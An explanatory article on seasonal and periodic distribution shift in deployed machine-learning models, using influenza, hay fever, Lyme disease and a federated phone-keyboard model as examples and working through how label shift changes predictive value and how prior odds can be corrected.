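# Seasonal and periodic shifts in real-world data, and what they do to deployed machine-learning systems

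## What it means for data to shift with the season

A seasonal shift is a change in a machine-learning model's input data that recurs at roughly the same time each year. For example, influenza rises in winter and hay fever in spring and summer, so the patients who visit a clinic in January differ as a group from those who visit in June. The same ideas apply to weekly and daily cycles.

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that must decide whether a patient has flu or hay fever. The two diseases have similar symptoms throughout the year, but one is far more common than the other depending on the season and on whether there is an outbreak. The best guess for a patient with a headache and sneezing can therefore differ between January and June, even if the symptoms are the same.

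Standard supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, assumes that the training data and the data in later use come from the same probability distribution. A process is stationary if its distribution does not change over time, and a distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution of the data it is used on. A model trained in the usual way cannot adjust its predictions to the season unless its inputs include the date or something that varies with it. The seasonal cycle therefore matters most for a fixed model, one that its operators leave unchanged after deployment.

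### A periodic shift, formally

Let x stand for the inputs, such as age and symptoms, and y for the outcome to predict, such as flu or hay fever. D_t(x, y) is then the joint distribution at time t: how probable each combination of inputs and outcome is among the cases arriving at that moment. In a stationary process D_t is the same for every t. In a periodic shift D_t varies, but

D_t = D_(t+T) for every t.

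The period T is the time the cycle takes to repeat. If T is one year, patients in the second week of January come from the same distribution every year, while January and July patients may come from different ones.

*PAMod*, a forecasting paper by Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), writes the same condition for a repeating cycle of length L, where D_t depends only on the position within the cycle, τ = t mod L. The paper adds that the best prediction then depends on τ as well as on the inputs, and that a model without τ has to fit one rule to a mixture of different distributions. The variance can cycle as well as the mean, and both repeat every 24 hours in the hourly transformer readings the paper plots.

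Phase is the point in the cycle at a given moment, for instance the number of weeks since the last peak. Amplitude is how far a quantity swings above and below its average. Both appear in the simplest model of a seasonal disease, which Ramanathan, Thenmozhi and colleagues (2020) use in *Assessing Seasonality Variation with Harmonic Regression*:

Z_t = μ + γ cos(2πt/T + φ) + ε_t

Here Z_t is the quantity being modeled, such as the number of cases in a month, μ is its baseline, γ is the amplitude and ε_t is random noise. The angle φ sets the phase at time zero, and so the date of the peak. Suppose flu accounts for 10% of a clinic's patients on average, with an amplitude of 6 percentage points. Its prevalence, the share of cases that belong to a given class at a given time, then ranges from 4% at the low point to 16% at the peak.

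A cosine curve rises and falls symmetrically, but case counts for many diseases do not. Ramanathan and colleagues warn that when a disease has a sharp peak and a long quiet period, standard cosine models may underestimate the peak and overestimate the trough. The fitted amplitude then probably understates how high cases rise in the worst weeks of the year.

### Cycles that keep time and cycles that do not

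Few real cycles satisfy D_t = D_(t+T) exactly. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) classifies the ways they can deviate from it. The paper defines a "concept" as the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and calls drift cyclical when two or more concepts recur in a specific order, as the four seasons do. Cycles can still differ in which of their features are constant.

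A fixed-frequency cycle always takes the same amount of time to complete, as the seasons do every 365.24 days. A cycle has a fixed onset if a state begins at the same time in every repetition, however long it lasts. Webb and colleagues give the example of a shop that opens at the same hour each day and then stays quiet for a period that varies from day to day.

Winter comes at a particular time of year, but its exact start and length vary, whereas a working day may start and end at precisely defined times. An operator can therefore tell the phase of a working day from a clock, but a calendar gives only the approximate phase of a flu season. If the flu season starts three weeks late, the data distribution in those weeks differs from that of the same weeks a year earlier, even though the seasonal cycle is intact.

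Some states recur with no fixed period. A person may use a phone app one way at home and another way at work. Each pattern returns whenever the person is back in that place, so location predicts the pattern better than time does.

Quasi-periodic series recur at intervals that vary from one cycle to the next, which places them between strict periodicity and free recurrence. *Approximately Equivariant Recurrent Generative Models for Quasi-Periodic Time Series* (2025) offers a practical criterion: the series must be divisible into cycles so that neighbouring ones look similar after rescaling and a little stretching or shifting in time. Annual epidemics are often better described as quasi-periodic than as strictly periodic.

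Webb and colleagues call drift inherently predictable only if its frequency, duration or onset is fixed, because past data can reveal the fixed element. Much of the drift due to time of day is predictable in this sense. The onset, duration and size of the drift in a stock-market crash are much harder to predict.

### Trends, outbreaks and chance

A rise in cases between September and December may be seasonal, or it may be part of a trend, a long-term movement that does not reverse when the year ends. Ramanathan and colleagues model both by adding a term for the year to their seasonal cosine. In their data on older Americans admitted to hospital with salmonella between 1991 and 2002, the count fell by about 7.4 a year, while the seasonal peak stayed around the beginning of August. With a trend like that, no value of T makes D_t equal to D_(t+T).

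A single outbreak is a shift that doesn't recur on a schedule. Webb and colleagues call a very short shift a "blip" and give the example of Cyber Monday, the day of online sales after Thanksgiving in the United States. Cyber Monday comes every year, so what is a blip in twelve months of sales data is part of the annual cycle when the data covers ten years.

Random variation occurs even when the distribution stays the same. If the true prevalence of flu is 10% and a clinic sees 100 patients a week, the weekly count of flu patients has a standard deviation of 3, so weeks with 7 or 13 cases are ordinary, and an operator who treats each one as a shift will be reacting to noise.

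One year of data is not enough to reliably distinguish a seasonal winter peak from a one-off epidemic or the steep part of a trend. All three can produce the same twelve monthly figures, and only further years show whether the rise comes back.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Knowing that D_t changes is not enough to choose a remedy. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x | y) P(y) = P(y | x) P(x),

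and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

**Label shift** is a change in P(y), how common each class is, while P(x | y), the features seen within each class, stays the same. Flu and hay fever are the model case: prevalence follows the season, and each disease keeps its own symptoms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, also use seasonal flu as their example. The probability of flu given the symptoms does change under label shift, but in a way that Wu and colleagues can write down exactly. With 0 marking the time of training,

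P_t(y | x) ∝ [P_t(y) / P_0(y)] × P_0(y | x).

The formula multiplies each disease's old probability by the ratio of the disease's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rest of the model doesn't need to change.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a model might use age and type of fracture to estimate whether an injured patient will need surgery. Icy pavements may bring in more elderly patients with broken hips in January, but a patient of a given age with a given fracture is as likely to need surgery then as in July. With unlimited training data, this shift would do little harm, because the model would have learned the right answer for every kind of patient. But real training sets are finite, and Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting for case-mix shift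 when developing clinical prediction models* that a model tends to be most accurate where its training data were most plentiful. The patients who arrive in January may not be the kind most common in those data.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. For example, a model might predict asthma attacks from age, inhaler use and recorded allergies. A patient with a pollen allergy has a higher risk in pollen season than in December, while the risk for a patient without one barely changes. Because the change differs between patients, adjusting for the overall number of attacks does not correct the model's predictions.

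The asthma example also shows that the type of shift depends partly on which inputs the model has. If they include the daily pollen count, the relation between inputs and outcome may hold all year, leaving only a covariate shift. More generally, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that a change in P(y | x) can come from a changed mechanism, a shift in the distribution of an unmeasured factor, or a change in which cases enter the data. These causes look alike statistically but need different solutions.

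These terms vary between papers. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, which includes all three types. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* defines covariate shift without requiring P(y | x) to stay fixed. Label shift also changes P(y | x), so "concept shift" is most useful as a name for changes in P(y | x) that prevalence alone does not explain.

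Types of shift can also occur together. The pandemic strain of H1N1 influenza reached Australia in May 2009, just before the usual winter flu season. *Comparison of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and Seasonal Influenza, Western Australia, 2009* (Carcione, Giele and colleagues, 2010) compares it with ordinary seasonal flu over ten weeks of that winter. The new strain accounted for 88% of 3,178 laboratory-confirmed infections. Its patients had a mean age of 27, against 35 for seasonal flu. Among the 1,159 patients whom nurses interviewed, fever (88% against 78%) and diarrhoea (19% against 12%) were more common with the new strain, while a runny nose was less common (57% against 66%).

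For a flu model trained on earlier winters, every part of the distribution would have changed. Flu became more common, as it does each winter, the people who had it were younger, and the probability of flu given the same symptoms changed. None of the three definitions strictly fits such a winter, because each holds part of the distribution constant. Butler and colleagues call this a joint shift and consider such shifts "more common than not in healthcare".

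Carcione and colleagues judged the differences in symptoms to be modest and of limited clinical importance. They compared one kind of flu with another, so their figures do not show how much accuracy a model separating flu from other illnesses would have lost. Symptoms can also change between flu seasons without a pandemic. In *Symptomatic Differences between Influenza A/H3N2 and A/H1N1 in Korea*, clinic patients had higher temperatures in a season when the H3N2 subtype dominated, and more muscle pain, cough and sore throat in an H1N1 season. Label shift is therefore an approximation for flu, and it is more accurate in some years than in others.

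### Measuring what a shift does to a model

A model's performance has several aspects, and a seasonal shift does not affect them equally.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, which *Perioperative risk scores* describes as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

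Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a large group a 20% chance of flu, about 20% of them have it. Studies report discrimination more often than calibration, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), even though poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

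Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, depends heavily on prevalence. In *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Influenza*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises laboratory directors that false positives are more likely when prevalence is low, generally at the beginning and end of the flu season.

Under pure label shift, a fixed model's AUROC does not change, because it measures how well the model ranks patients with flu above patients without it, and the mix of patients within each group stays the same. Calibration and positive predictive value do change with the season, so an operator who monitors only the AUROC can miss the effect entirely.

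Two consecutive winters in Novi Sad, Serbia, show how large the shift can be. For *Diagnostic Significance of Influenza Symptoms and Signs, and Their Variation by Type/Subtype*, Miljković, Patić and colleagues (2025) tested outpatients aged 15 and over who had at least one symptom suggestive of flu. In the first winter, 12.2% of 679 patients had flu, as did 35% of the patients with fever. In the second, 3.8% of 755 patients had flu, and at most 9.2% of the patients with any given symptom had it.

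Most of that fall is label shift. The likelihood ratio of fever, which is how many times more common fever is among patients with flu than among those without, was 3.85 in the first winter. Multiplying the odds of flu before examination by this ratio gives the odds after finding a fever. If the ratio had stayed the same, the lower prevalence alone would have cut the predictive value of fever from 35% to about 13%. But the ratio dropped to 2.47, which lowered the predictive value further, to about 9%.

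The change came from the patients without flu. Miljković and colleagues' figures imply that about 23% of them had a fever in the first winter and about 38% in the second. These patients have a mixture of other illnesses, including COVID-19, which rise and fall on their own schedules.

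## Cycles to expect in health data and other data streams

Influenza has one of the most closely measured cycles in health data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes several weekly series on it. The size of the same season differs greatly between them because each series counts something different.

### What each flu series counts

Clinical laboratories report the share of respiratory specimens that test positive for flu. According to CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season*, these laboratories test mainly to diagnose patients, so the figure describes people a clinician chose to test.

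Doctors' offices and clinics in a network called ILINet report the share of visits for influenza-like illness, which means a fever plus a cough or sore throat. The definition doesn't require a test, so it includes COVID-19, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and any other infection with the same symptoms.

Emergency departments report the share of visits that end in a diagnosis of flu. Hospitals report how many patients they admit with laboratory-confirmed flu.

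The table below compares two weeks of the 2025–26 season, using figures from CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* for each week. Flu-like illness peaked in the winter week, which ended December 27, 2025. The summer week ended July 4, 2026.

| Series | Late December | Early July | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimens positive for flu | 32.9% | 0.6% | about 60 |
| Outpatient visits for flu-like illness | 8.2% | 1.0% | about 8 |
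| Emergency visits with a flu diagnosis | 8.3% | 0.1% | about 80 |
| Hospital admissions with confirmed flu | 33,301 | 717 | about 46 |

The ratio for emergency visits is rough because a rounded 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. The previous season, 2024–25, had a similar range. The share of positive specimens ran from 0.4% to 31.6%, flu-like illness peaked at 7.9% of outpatient visits, and flu peaked at 8.4% of emergency visits.

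Flu-like illness has the smallest swing because other infections continue through the summer. In early July, 1% of outpatient visits were still for a fever with a cough or sore throat. Very few of those patients could have had flu, since fewer than 1% of specimens tested positive.

The best series to use depends on which patients the model is used on. For a model that estimates the chance of flu in people with a fever and a cough, the share of positive specimens is the closest match, although clinicians do not test every such patient. For a model that runs on all emergency department patients, the share of emergency visits is a better match. The ILINet figure measures how common flu-like symptoms are, so an operator who mistook it for the prevalence of flu would estimate that 1% of patients had flu in July, about ten times flu's share of emergency visits.

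Counts vary even more than shares. Laboratories found 23,271 positive specimens in the December week, 194 times the 120 they found in the July week. Part of that fall came from reduced testing, which dropped from 70,757 specimens to 21,609. A training set containing every test result from a full year would therefore have far more winter cases than summer ones, because of clinicians' testing decisions as well as the virus.

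The set of reporting clinics can also change from year to year, so CDC advises comparing flu seasons by how far flu-like illness peaks above each season's baseline, the level CDC uses to mark elevated activity. The peak was 4.9 percentage points above baseline in 2024–25, compared with 5.3 in 2017–18 and 5.4 in the 2009–10 pandemic season. In 2025–26, when the baseline was 3.1%, the peak was about 5 points above baseline.

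### The shape of a flu season

CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* shows how fast the change can be. Flu-like illness accounted for 1.6% of outpatient visits at the start of October 2025 and 3.3% in the week ending December 6. Three weeks later it reached 8.3% (revised up slightly from the figure CDC first published), and three weeks after that it had fallen to 4.4%.

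The season had a narrow peak followed by a long plateau. After its initial decline, the share stayed between 4.4% and 4.7% from mid-January to the third week of February before falling below 4%.

A cosine curve fits the seasonal pattern of flu-like illness badly. The midpoint between the winter high of 8.3% and the July figure of 1.0% is about 4.7%. Flu-like illness was at or above that level in only five weeks of the season, whereas a cosine with the same high and low would be above it for half the year. An operator who models flu with a single annual cosine will therefore expect too much flu in the spring and autumn and too little at Christmas. Ramanathan and colleagues warned of this error for diseases with a sharp peak.

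Part of the shoulder came from children and young adults. In CDC's *U.S. Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet)*, flu-like illness among patients aged 5 to 24 fell from 15.0% of visits in late December to 7.4% in mid-January, then rose to 8.5% by mid-February. Influenza B, a second type of flu virus, may explain some of this. Budd (2026) reported in a CDC presentation, *Influenza Activity in the United States*, that influenza B became more common in the later weeks of the season and affected children aged 5 to 17 the most. The reopening of schools in January is another likely cause.

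Flu's share of emergency visits rose more slowly in the 2024–25 season, from about 1.1% in the week ending December 7 to 8.4% in the week ending February 1, with a pause around the New Year. CDC often sees such a pause and attributes it partly to changes in when people seek care over the holidays.

### Seasons that come early or late

The date of the peak varies more than the height of the summer low. In CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* for the week ending August 23, 2025, 0.4% of specimens were positive, close to the 0.6% of July 2026. The winter peaks of four recent seasons were further apart, both in size and in timing:

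| Season | Week ending | Flu's share of emergency visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | November 26 | 6.7% |
| 2023–24 | December 30 | 5.8% |
| 2024–25 | February 1 | 8.4% |
| 2025–26 | December 27 | 8.3% |

The first three rows give the week in which emergency visits peaked, and the last row gives the week in which flu-like illness peaked. The earliest and latest dates are nearly ten weeks apart.

Early peaks have been more common lately. By Budd's count, three of the five seasons since the COVID-19 pandemic peaked in December. From 1997–98 until the pandemic, 23% of seasons peaked in November or December. Five seasons are too few to show that the cycle has shifted permanently, but a model that learned the date of the peak from older data would probably predict a date that is too late.

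The 2026–27 season began earlier still. *Influenza Season Is Here Early This Year* (2026), by Epic Research, the research arm of a health-records company, found 140.6 flu visits per 100,000 patients in the week of September 13. In 2024 and 2025, the rate did not reach 140 until early November, about seven weeks later in the year.

*Outbreak Outlook* (Rivers, 2026) reported that by mid-November flu accounted for 2.2% of emergency visits, against 0.4% in the same week of 2025, and that 11.3% of specimens were positive, against less than 2%. A model that used the previous November's prevalence would have predicted less than a fifth of the actual flu cases in an emergency department. Flu-like illness had increased much less, to 3.2% of outpatient visits, about one and a half times its level in early November 2025.

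The 2022–23 flu season was a recent precedent, with 14.7% of specimens positive around Thanksgiving (Gibbs, 2026, *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving*). An operator would have had this example of an early season to train or test on only if their data went back to autumn 2022.

An early start to the flu season is a poor guide to how high it will peak. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) makes this point in its issue for the week ending November 21. Its forecasts for three weeks later, the week ending December 12, ranged from 2% to 9.2% for flu's share of emergency visits and from 10,900 to 41,400 for new hospital admissions.

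ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026) reported on December 4 that about 5% of visits to doctors' offices during Thanksgiving week were for flu-like illness. The share was 3.0% in Thanksgiving week of 2025.

Timing also differs by region. In 2024–25, flu-like illness peaked in the week ending December 28 in the western regions and in the week ending February 8 in New England and the Midwest. It stayed above the regional baseline for 12 weeks in the Mountain states and 22 weeks in New England. The highest weekly share of emergency visits ranged from 5.5% to 10.9% across regions. A national curve averages over these differences, so it is usually flatter and longer than a single hospital's curve.

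In the southern hemisphere, winter and the busiest hospital months fall in the middle of the calendar year. A children's hospital in Perth, Australia, had 214 visits a day in August and 161 in January. A model that learned monthly patterns in Boston would apply them at the wrong time of year in Perth.

Other winter viruses do not always rise and fall with flu. Rivers reported that hospital admissions for RSV in mid-November 2026 were about level with the year before, while flu was far above its level a year earlier. COVID-19 was steady at 0.5% of emergency visits. For a model that separates flu from other infections, the mix of patients in the "not flu" class therefore changes too, as it did in the Serbian clinics where fever became more common among patients without flu.

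The dominant strain changes too. Budd reports that H3N2 made up 87% of the influenza A viruses that laboratories subtyped in 2025–26. In the week ending November 21, 2026, CDC found that 98.8% were H1N1. The Korean clinic study found different symptoms in H3N2 and H1N1 seasons, so if a model is trained on data from the winter of 2025–26, flu patients a year later may have somewhat different symptoms from those in its training data, and the number of patients at each date may also differ.

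### Changes in who comes to the clinic

Flu season also changes the mix of patients' ages. In the 2025–26 season, flu-like illness accounted for 19.9% of visits by children under 5 at the peak and 3.5% in early July. Among people aged 65 and over, the share ranged from 4.9% to 0.4%. The range was 16 percentage points in the youngest group and under 5 in the oldest, though the proportional change was larger in the oldest. A children's clinic and a geriatric clinic therefore need separate estimates of the seasonal effect.

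Flu-like illness also peaks at different times in different age groups. Among people aged 65 and over, it peaked one week later than it did nationally in both 2024–25 and 2025–26.

The age mix of patients with flu-like illness changed rapidly over the Christmas holidays. In the week ending December 20, 2025, people aged 5 to 24 made up 41% of these patients and people aged 65 and over made up 10%, according to CDC case counts. Two weeks later the shares were 24% and 18%. By mid-February they were 38% and 10%. School closures and family gatherings probably explain the temporary shift.

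Most clinical models use age as a feature, and the ILINet counts suggest that correcting only for the number of flu cases would leave an error around the New Year, when patients are older than at any other point in the season. However, the counts do not separate flu from other infections, so the ages of flu patients may not have changed to the same degree.

The age mix of all outpatients also changes. Among the clinics that report visits by age, children under 5 accounted for 7.8% of all visits in the week ending December 27, 2025, and 4.9% in the week ending July 4, 2026. Their visits fell by 41%, while visits by people aged 65 and over rose slightly. Even a model for a condition unrelated to flu would receive data on fewer small children in summer, which is a covariate shift.

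Holidays add a short cycle because they reduce the number of routine appointments. In Thanksgiving week of 2025, for example, visits for flu-like illness rose 6% over the week before, from 66,225 to 70,418, but total visits fell 14%, from 2.66 million to 2.30 million. The share of visits for flu-like illness therefore rose from 2.5% to 3.1%.

Holding the total number of visits constant separates the two causes. With 2.66 million visits, 70,418 cases would have been 2.6% of the total. About a quarter of the rise therefore came from more illness, and the rest from fewer visits for other reasons.

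At Christmas the proportions were roughly reversed. Cases rose by 25% in a week while total visits fell by 8%, so the increase in illness accounted for about 70% of the rise in the share. CDC mentions the effect of fewer routine visits in its report for that week.

A model that runs on all patients does receive a higher share of flu-like illness that week, whatever the cause, but the same rise is misleading to an operator trying to judge whether an epidemic has begun. Plotting the number of cases and the total number of visits separately avoids the confusion.

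The drop at Thanksgiving also differed by age. Visits fell by 17% among people aged 5 to 24 and by 13% among those aged 65 and over, but by only 2% among children under 5. Parents are presumably less likely to postpone an appointment for a sick toddler than one for a routine check-up. An operator can mark such holidays in advance.

### Hay fever and Lyme disease

Hay fever peaks when flu is low. The most complete figures come from Germany, where about 88% of the population has statutory health insurance and doctors submit a claim for each patient every quarter. *External validity of Google search queries for seasonal and cross-annual trends* (Kohring, Akmatov and colleagues, 2025) used these claims to count new diagnoses of hay fever and of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, from 2013 to 2021. A case counted as new if the patient had no such diagnosis in the previous three years.

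Every year, new hay-fever diagnoses were highest from April to June and lowest from October to December. On average, the highest quarter had 3.0 times as many as the lowest quarter of the same year. Over the whole period, the highest quarterly rate was 59 per 10,000 people, in the second quarter of 2013, and the lowest was 16, in the fourth quarter of 2017.

New Lyme disease diagnoses peaked later, from July to September, and were lowest from January to March. The highest quarter had on average 4.2 times as many as the lowest.

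These ratios look small beside those for flu partly because they come from quarterly figures, which flatten peaks. For example, flu-like illness averaged 3.1% of US visits over the last 13 weeks of 2025, although its weekly share passed 8%. Weekly hay-fever figures would probably show more than a threefold swing.

The claims also count only new diagnoses, so they leave out someone who has seen a doctor about hay fever every spring for years. They therefore measure when doctors first record the disease, not how many patients have symptoms in a given week, which is what a diagnostic model would need. Some of the autumn diagnoses may also come from patients who mention their spring symptoms at a later appointment.

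Hay fever diagnoses vary over the years as well as with the seasons. New diagnoses fell by 14% between 2013 and 2017, then rose by 32% to reach 139 per 10,000 people a year in 2021. Pollen is one possible reason for a long-term rise. Kohring and colleagues cite German measurements from 2001 to 2021 in which most types of allergy-relevant pollen increased. The difference between the highest and lowest years was about a third, far less than the threefold difference between seasons.

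### Where internet searches follow illness

Insurance claims arrive late, whereas Google publishes search volumes almost immediately through Google Trends. Kohring and colleagues tested whether searches could substitute for clinical records. They added up the monthly number of German searches for "heuschnupfen" (hay fever) and "borreliose" (Lyme disease) by quarter, and scaled both searches and diagnoses to a maximum of 100. They then calculated the correlation between the two series, where 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means no linear relation.

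The match was close by quarter, with correlations of 0.97 for hay fever and 0.86 for Lyme disease, but poor by year, with a correlation of 0.25 for hay fever and none for Lyme disease. Nine German states require doctors or laboratories to report Lyme disease, and these official notifications had a correlation with searches of 0.69 by quarter and −0.19 by year.

The simplest explanation is that diagnoses vary much more within a year than between years. Hay-fever diagnoses triple between autumn and spring, so searches can correlate highly with them just by following that seasonal change. From one year to the next, diagnoses change by 14% at most, and a news story about allergies or ticks could easily change searches by more. Kohring and colleagues could not measure the effect of media coverage, and they warn that Google may change how it produces the data.

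Both results are weaker than they look. Any two series that peak each spring and fall each autumn will correlate strongly, even if neither can be used to tell whether a particular spring is worse than usual. A stricter test would subtract each quarter's long-run average from both series and compare what remains. Kohring and colleagues acknowledge that simple correlations have limited meaning for such data.

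The yearly comparison uses only nine points, so a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The study gives no reason to trust searches as a measure of yearly changes, but it does not prove that searches fail to follow them.

Kohring and colleagues also suggest that searches could give early warning of a shift in the start of the pollen season. That is plausible, because search data come out weekly or monthly, but their comparison could not test it. They note that quarterly data can conceal such shifts, and a season that began three weeks early would barely alter a quarterly total.

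The other studies that Kohring and colleagues review had mixed results. A French team found a clear but modest correlation between hay-fever searches and pollen concentrations. The team also found that people in different European countries use different terms for their symptoms, so a search term that works in one country may miss most sufferers in another. An earlier study of Lyme disease in Germany found that adding search data to official notifications did not improve forecasts, even though the two series had matched well in the past.

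For someone running a clinical model, search data is therefore most useful for roughly estimating a disease's usual annual cycle when no clinical series is available. It is weak evidence of how much disease to expect this year compared with last.

### A daily cycle in phone data

Outside health, one of the clearest accounts of a cycle in a working machine-learning system comes from Google's phone keyboard. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that helped the keyboard decide when to suggest a web search. If someone typed the name of a restaurant, for example, the keyboard might offer to look it up. The model predicted whether the user would tap on the suggestion, and the keyboard hid suggestions with a low score.

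Google trained it by federated learning, which keeps the training data on users' phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone updates the model using its own stored examples and returns only the changes, which the server averages. To avoid slowing phones down or using up mobile data, the system trained only on phones that were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi.

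Most phones meet those conditions at night. A training round needed at least 80 phones, and 80% of them had to report back within two minutes. Rounds often succeeded around midnight Pacific time, while training almost stopped around noon.

The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was highest during the North American day, when few phones were training, and fell at night, when more were. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher daytime loss to which phones were available then. A phone that is charging at midday may be an older one with a worn battery. Many of the other phones were in or near India, where it was night. The system was meant to select users in the United States and Canada, but it relied on a phone's language and country setting, and many phones in India came set to US English.

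The cycle came mainly from changes in which users' phones took part in training. Each phone stored examples as its owner typed and trained on them later, while it was charging, so a round at midnight could use suggestions that people had seen at lunchtime. The model's inputs already included the hour and day when each suggestion appeared, but these could not show that the phones taking part at noon belonged to a different population.

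The loss rose each day because different phones were evaluating the model, not because the model had become worse. The same model would score better at midnight than at noon. An engineer comparing two versions should test both over the same full days. Otherwise, the engineer could mistake the effect of different test hours for a difference in quality.

Google later corrected the selection by country, so today's keyboard may not have a cycle of the same size. But any system that collects data only under certain conditions, such as when a device is charging or a clinic is open, can pick up a cycle from those conditions, even if the behavior it measures is constant.

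Some streams have daily, weekly and annual cycles at once. The reporting interval limits which cycles an operator can see. Weekly totals hide any difference between Mondays and Sundays, and quarterly totals hide the start of a pollen season.

### The cycles side by side

The type of shift in this table is inferred from what each series counts. Confirming it would require data on the features of individual cases within each class.

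| Stream | Period and timing | Size of swing | Likely type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu among US specimens tested | One year; peak date varies by weeks | 32.9% in late December, 0.6% in early July | Mostly label shift |
| Flu among US emergency visits | One year; peak date varies by weeks | 8.3% to 0.1% | Mostly label shift |
| Flu-like illness among US outpatients | One year; narrow peak, long shoulder | 8.2% to 1.0% | Label shift, with a changing mix of viruses |
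| Ages of US patients with flu-like illness | One year; changes over the Christmas holidays | Ages 5–24 from 41% to 24% in two weeks | Change in features within a class |
| Children under 5 among US outpatients | One year | 7.8% in late December, 4.9% in early July | Covariate shift |
| US outpatient visits at Thanksgiving | One year; known date | Total visits down 14% in a week | Covariate and label shift |
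| New hay-fever diagnoses in Germany | One year; peak April–June | Threefold between quarters | Label shift, plus a trend |
| New Lyme disease diagnoses in Germany | One year; peak July–September | Fourfold between quarters | Label shift |
| Phones training Google's keyboard model | One day; peak near midnight Pacific time | Frequent rounds at midnight, almost none at noon | Covariate shift, possibly concept shift |

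## Working out how much a cycle harms a fixed model

How much a cycle harms a fixed model depends on the size of the cycle and the kinds of error the model makes. For example, a hypothetical classifier decides whether a patient has flu or hay fever, and it is right for 85% of patients with each disease. Half the patients in its training data had flu, but at the clinic that uses it, 90% have flu in January and 10% in June. Each disease causes the same symptoms all year, so this is a pure label shift.

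### The same classifier in January and June

For every 1,000 patients, the classifier produces these results:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with flu | 900 | 100 |
| Patients with hay fever | 100 | 900 |
| Correct flu calls | 765 | 85 |
| False flu calls | 15 | 135 |
| Correct hay-fever calls | 85 | 765 |
| False hay-fever calls (missed flu) | 135 | 15 |
| Share of flu calls that are correct | 98% | 39% |
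| Share of all calls that are correct | 85% | 85% |

The positive predictive value of a flu call depends on the prevalence of flu, π, and on two properties of the classifier. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of flu patients it calls flu. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of hay-fever patients it calls hay fever. Then

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Se_h) × (1 − π)], where Se_h = Sp.

In January, the share of flu calls that are correct is 0.765 / (0.765 + 0.015), or 98%. In June, it is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135), or 39%. A doctor who learned in January to trust the flu calls would be misled by about three in five of them in June.

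Accuracy does not show this. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each disease is, and here both are 85%, so it stays at 85% whatever the mix of patients. In June, diagnosing every patient with hay fever would be right 90% of the time, which is more accurate than using the classifier.

Equal error rates are a special case. If the sensitivity were 95% and the specificity 75%, accuracy would be 93% in January and 77% in June. An operator might conclude that the model had decayed over the spring, even though only the mix of patients had changed.

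Real swings can be even larger. Flu's share of US laboratory specimens was 32.9% in late December 2025 and 0.6% in early July 2026. With the same 85% sensitivity and specificity, the share of flu calls that are correct would fall from 74% to 3%.

### Correcting the odds

If the model outputs probabilities, an operator can correct them for the season. The correction is easiest to derive with odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. For a patient with symptoms x, Bayes' rule gives

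odds of flu given x = [P(x | flu) / P(x | hay fever)] × [P(flu) / P(hay fever)].

The likelihood ratio, in the first bracket, compares how common these symptoms are in the two diseases. Label shift leaves it unchanged. The prior odds, in the second bracket, follow the season. Dividing the equation for the current month by the equation for the training data cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves

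corrected odds = model's odds × (current prior odds / training prior odds).

Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.70 probability of flu, or odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Half the patients in the training data had flu, so the prior odds there were 1. In January the prior odds are 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the corrected odds are 21 and the probability is 0.95. In June the prior odds are 1/9, so the corrected odds are 0.26 and the probability is 0.21, which makes hay fever the more likely diagnosis for the same symptoms.

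The correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. If a model predicts flu when its score is above 0.5, the threshold on the original score should be 0.90 in June and 0.10 in January.

The accuracy this correction recovers depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose the evidence for flu follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for each disease, spaced so that the uncorrected model is right 85% of the time. The corrected model would be right for 93% of patients in both months, so outdated prior odds cause more than half of the fixed model's errors.

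This gain comes with more missed cases. In June, 75% of the corrected model's flu calls would be right, but it would detect only 49% of the patients who have flu. A clinic that considers a missed case worse than a false alarm should use a lower threshold.

The rule assumes label shift, an assumption that suits problems where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2023, *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*).

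The rule also needs the current prevalence, and last year's figure can be badly wrong. Early in the 2026 flu season, an operator who used the share of positive specimens from mid-November a year earlier would have underestimated every patient's odds of flu by a factor of at least six. A patient with an even chance of flu would have received a probability below 14%. Some methods instead estimate the current prevalence from the model's own outputs, without labels.

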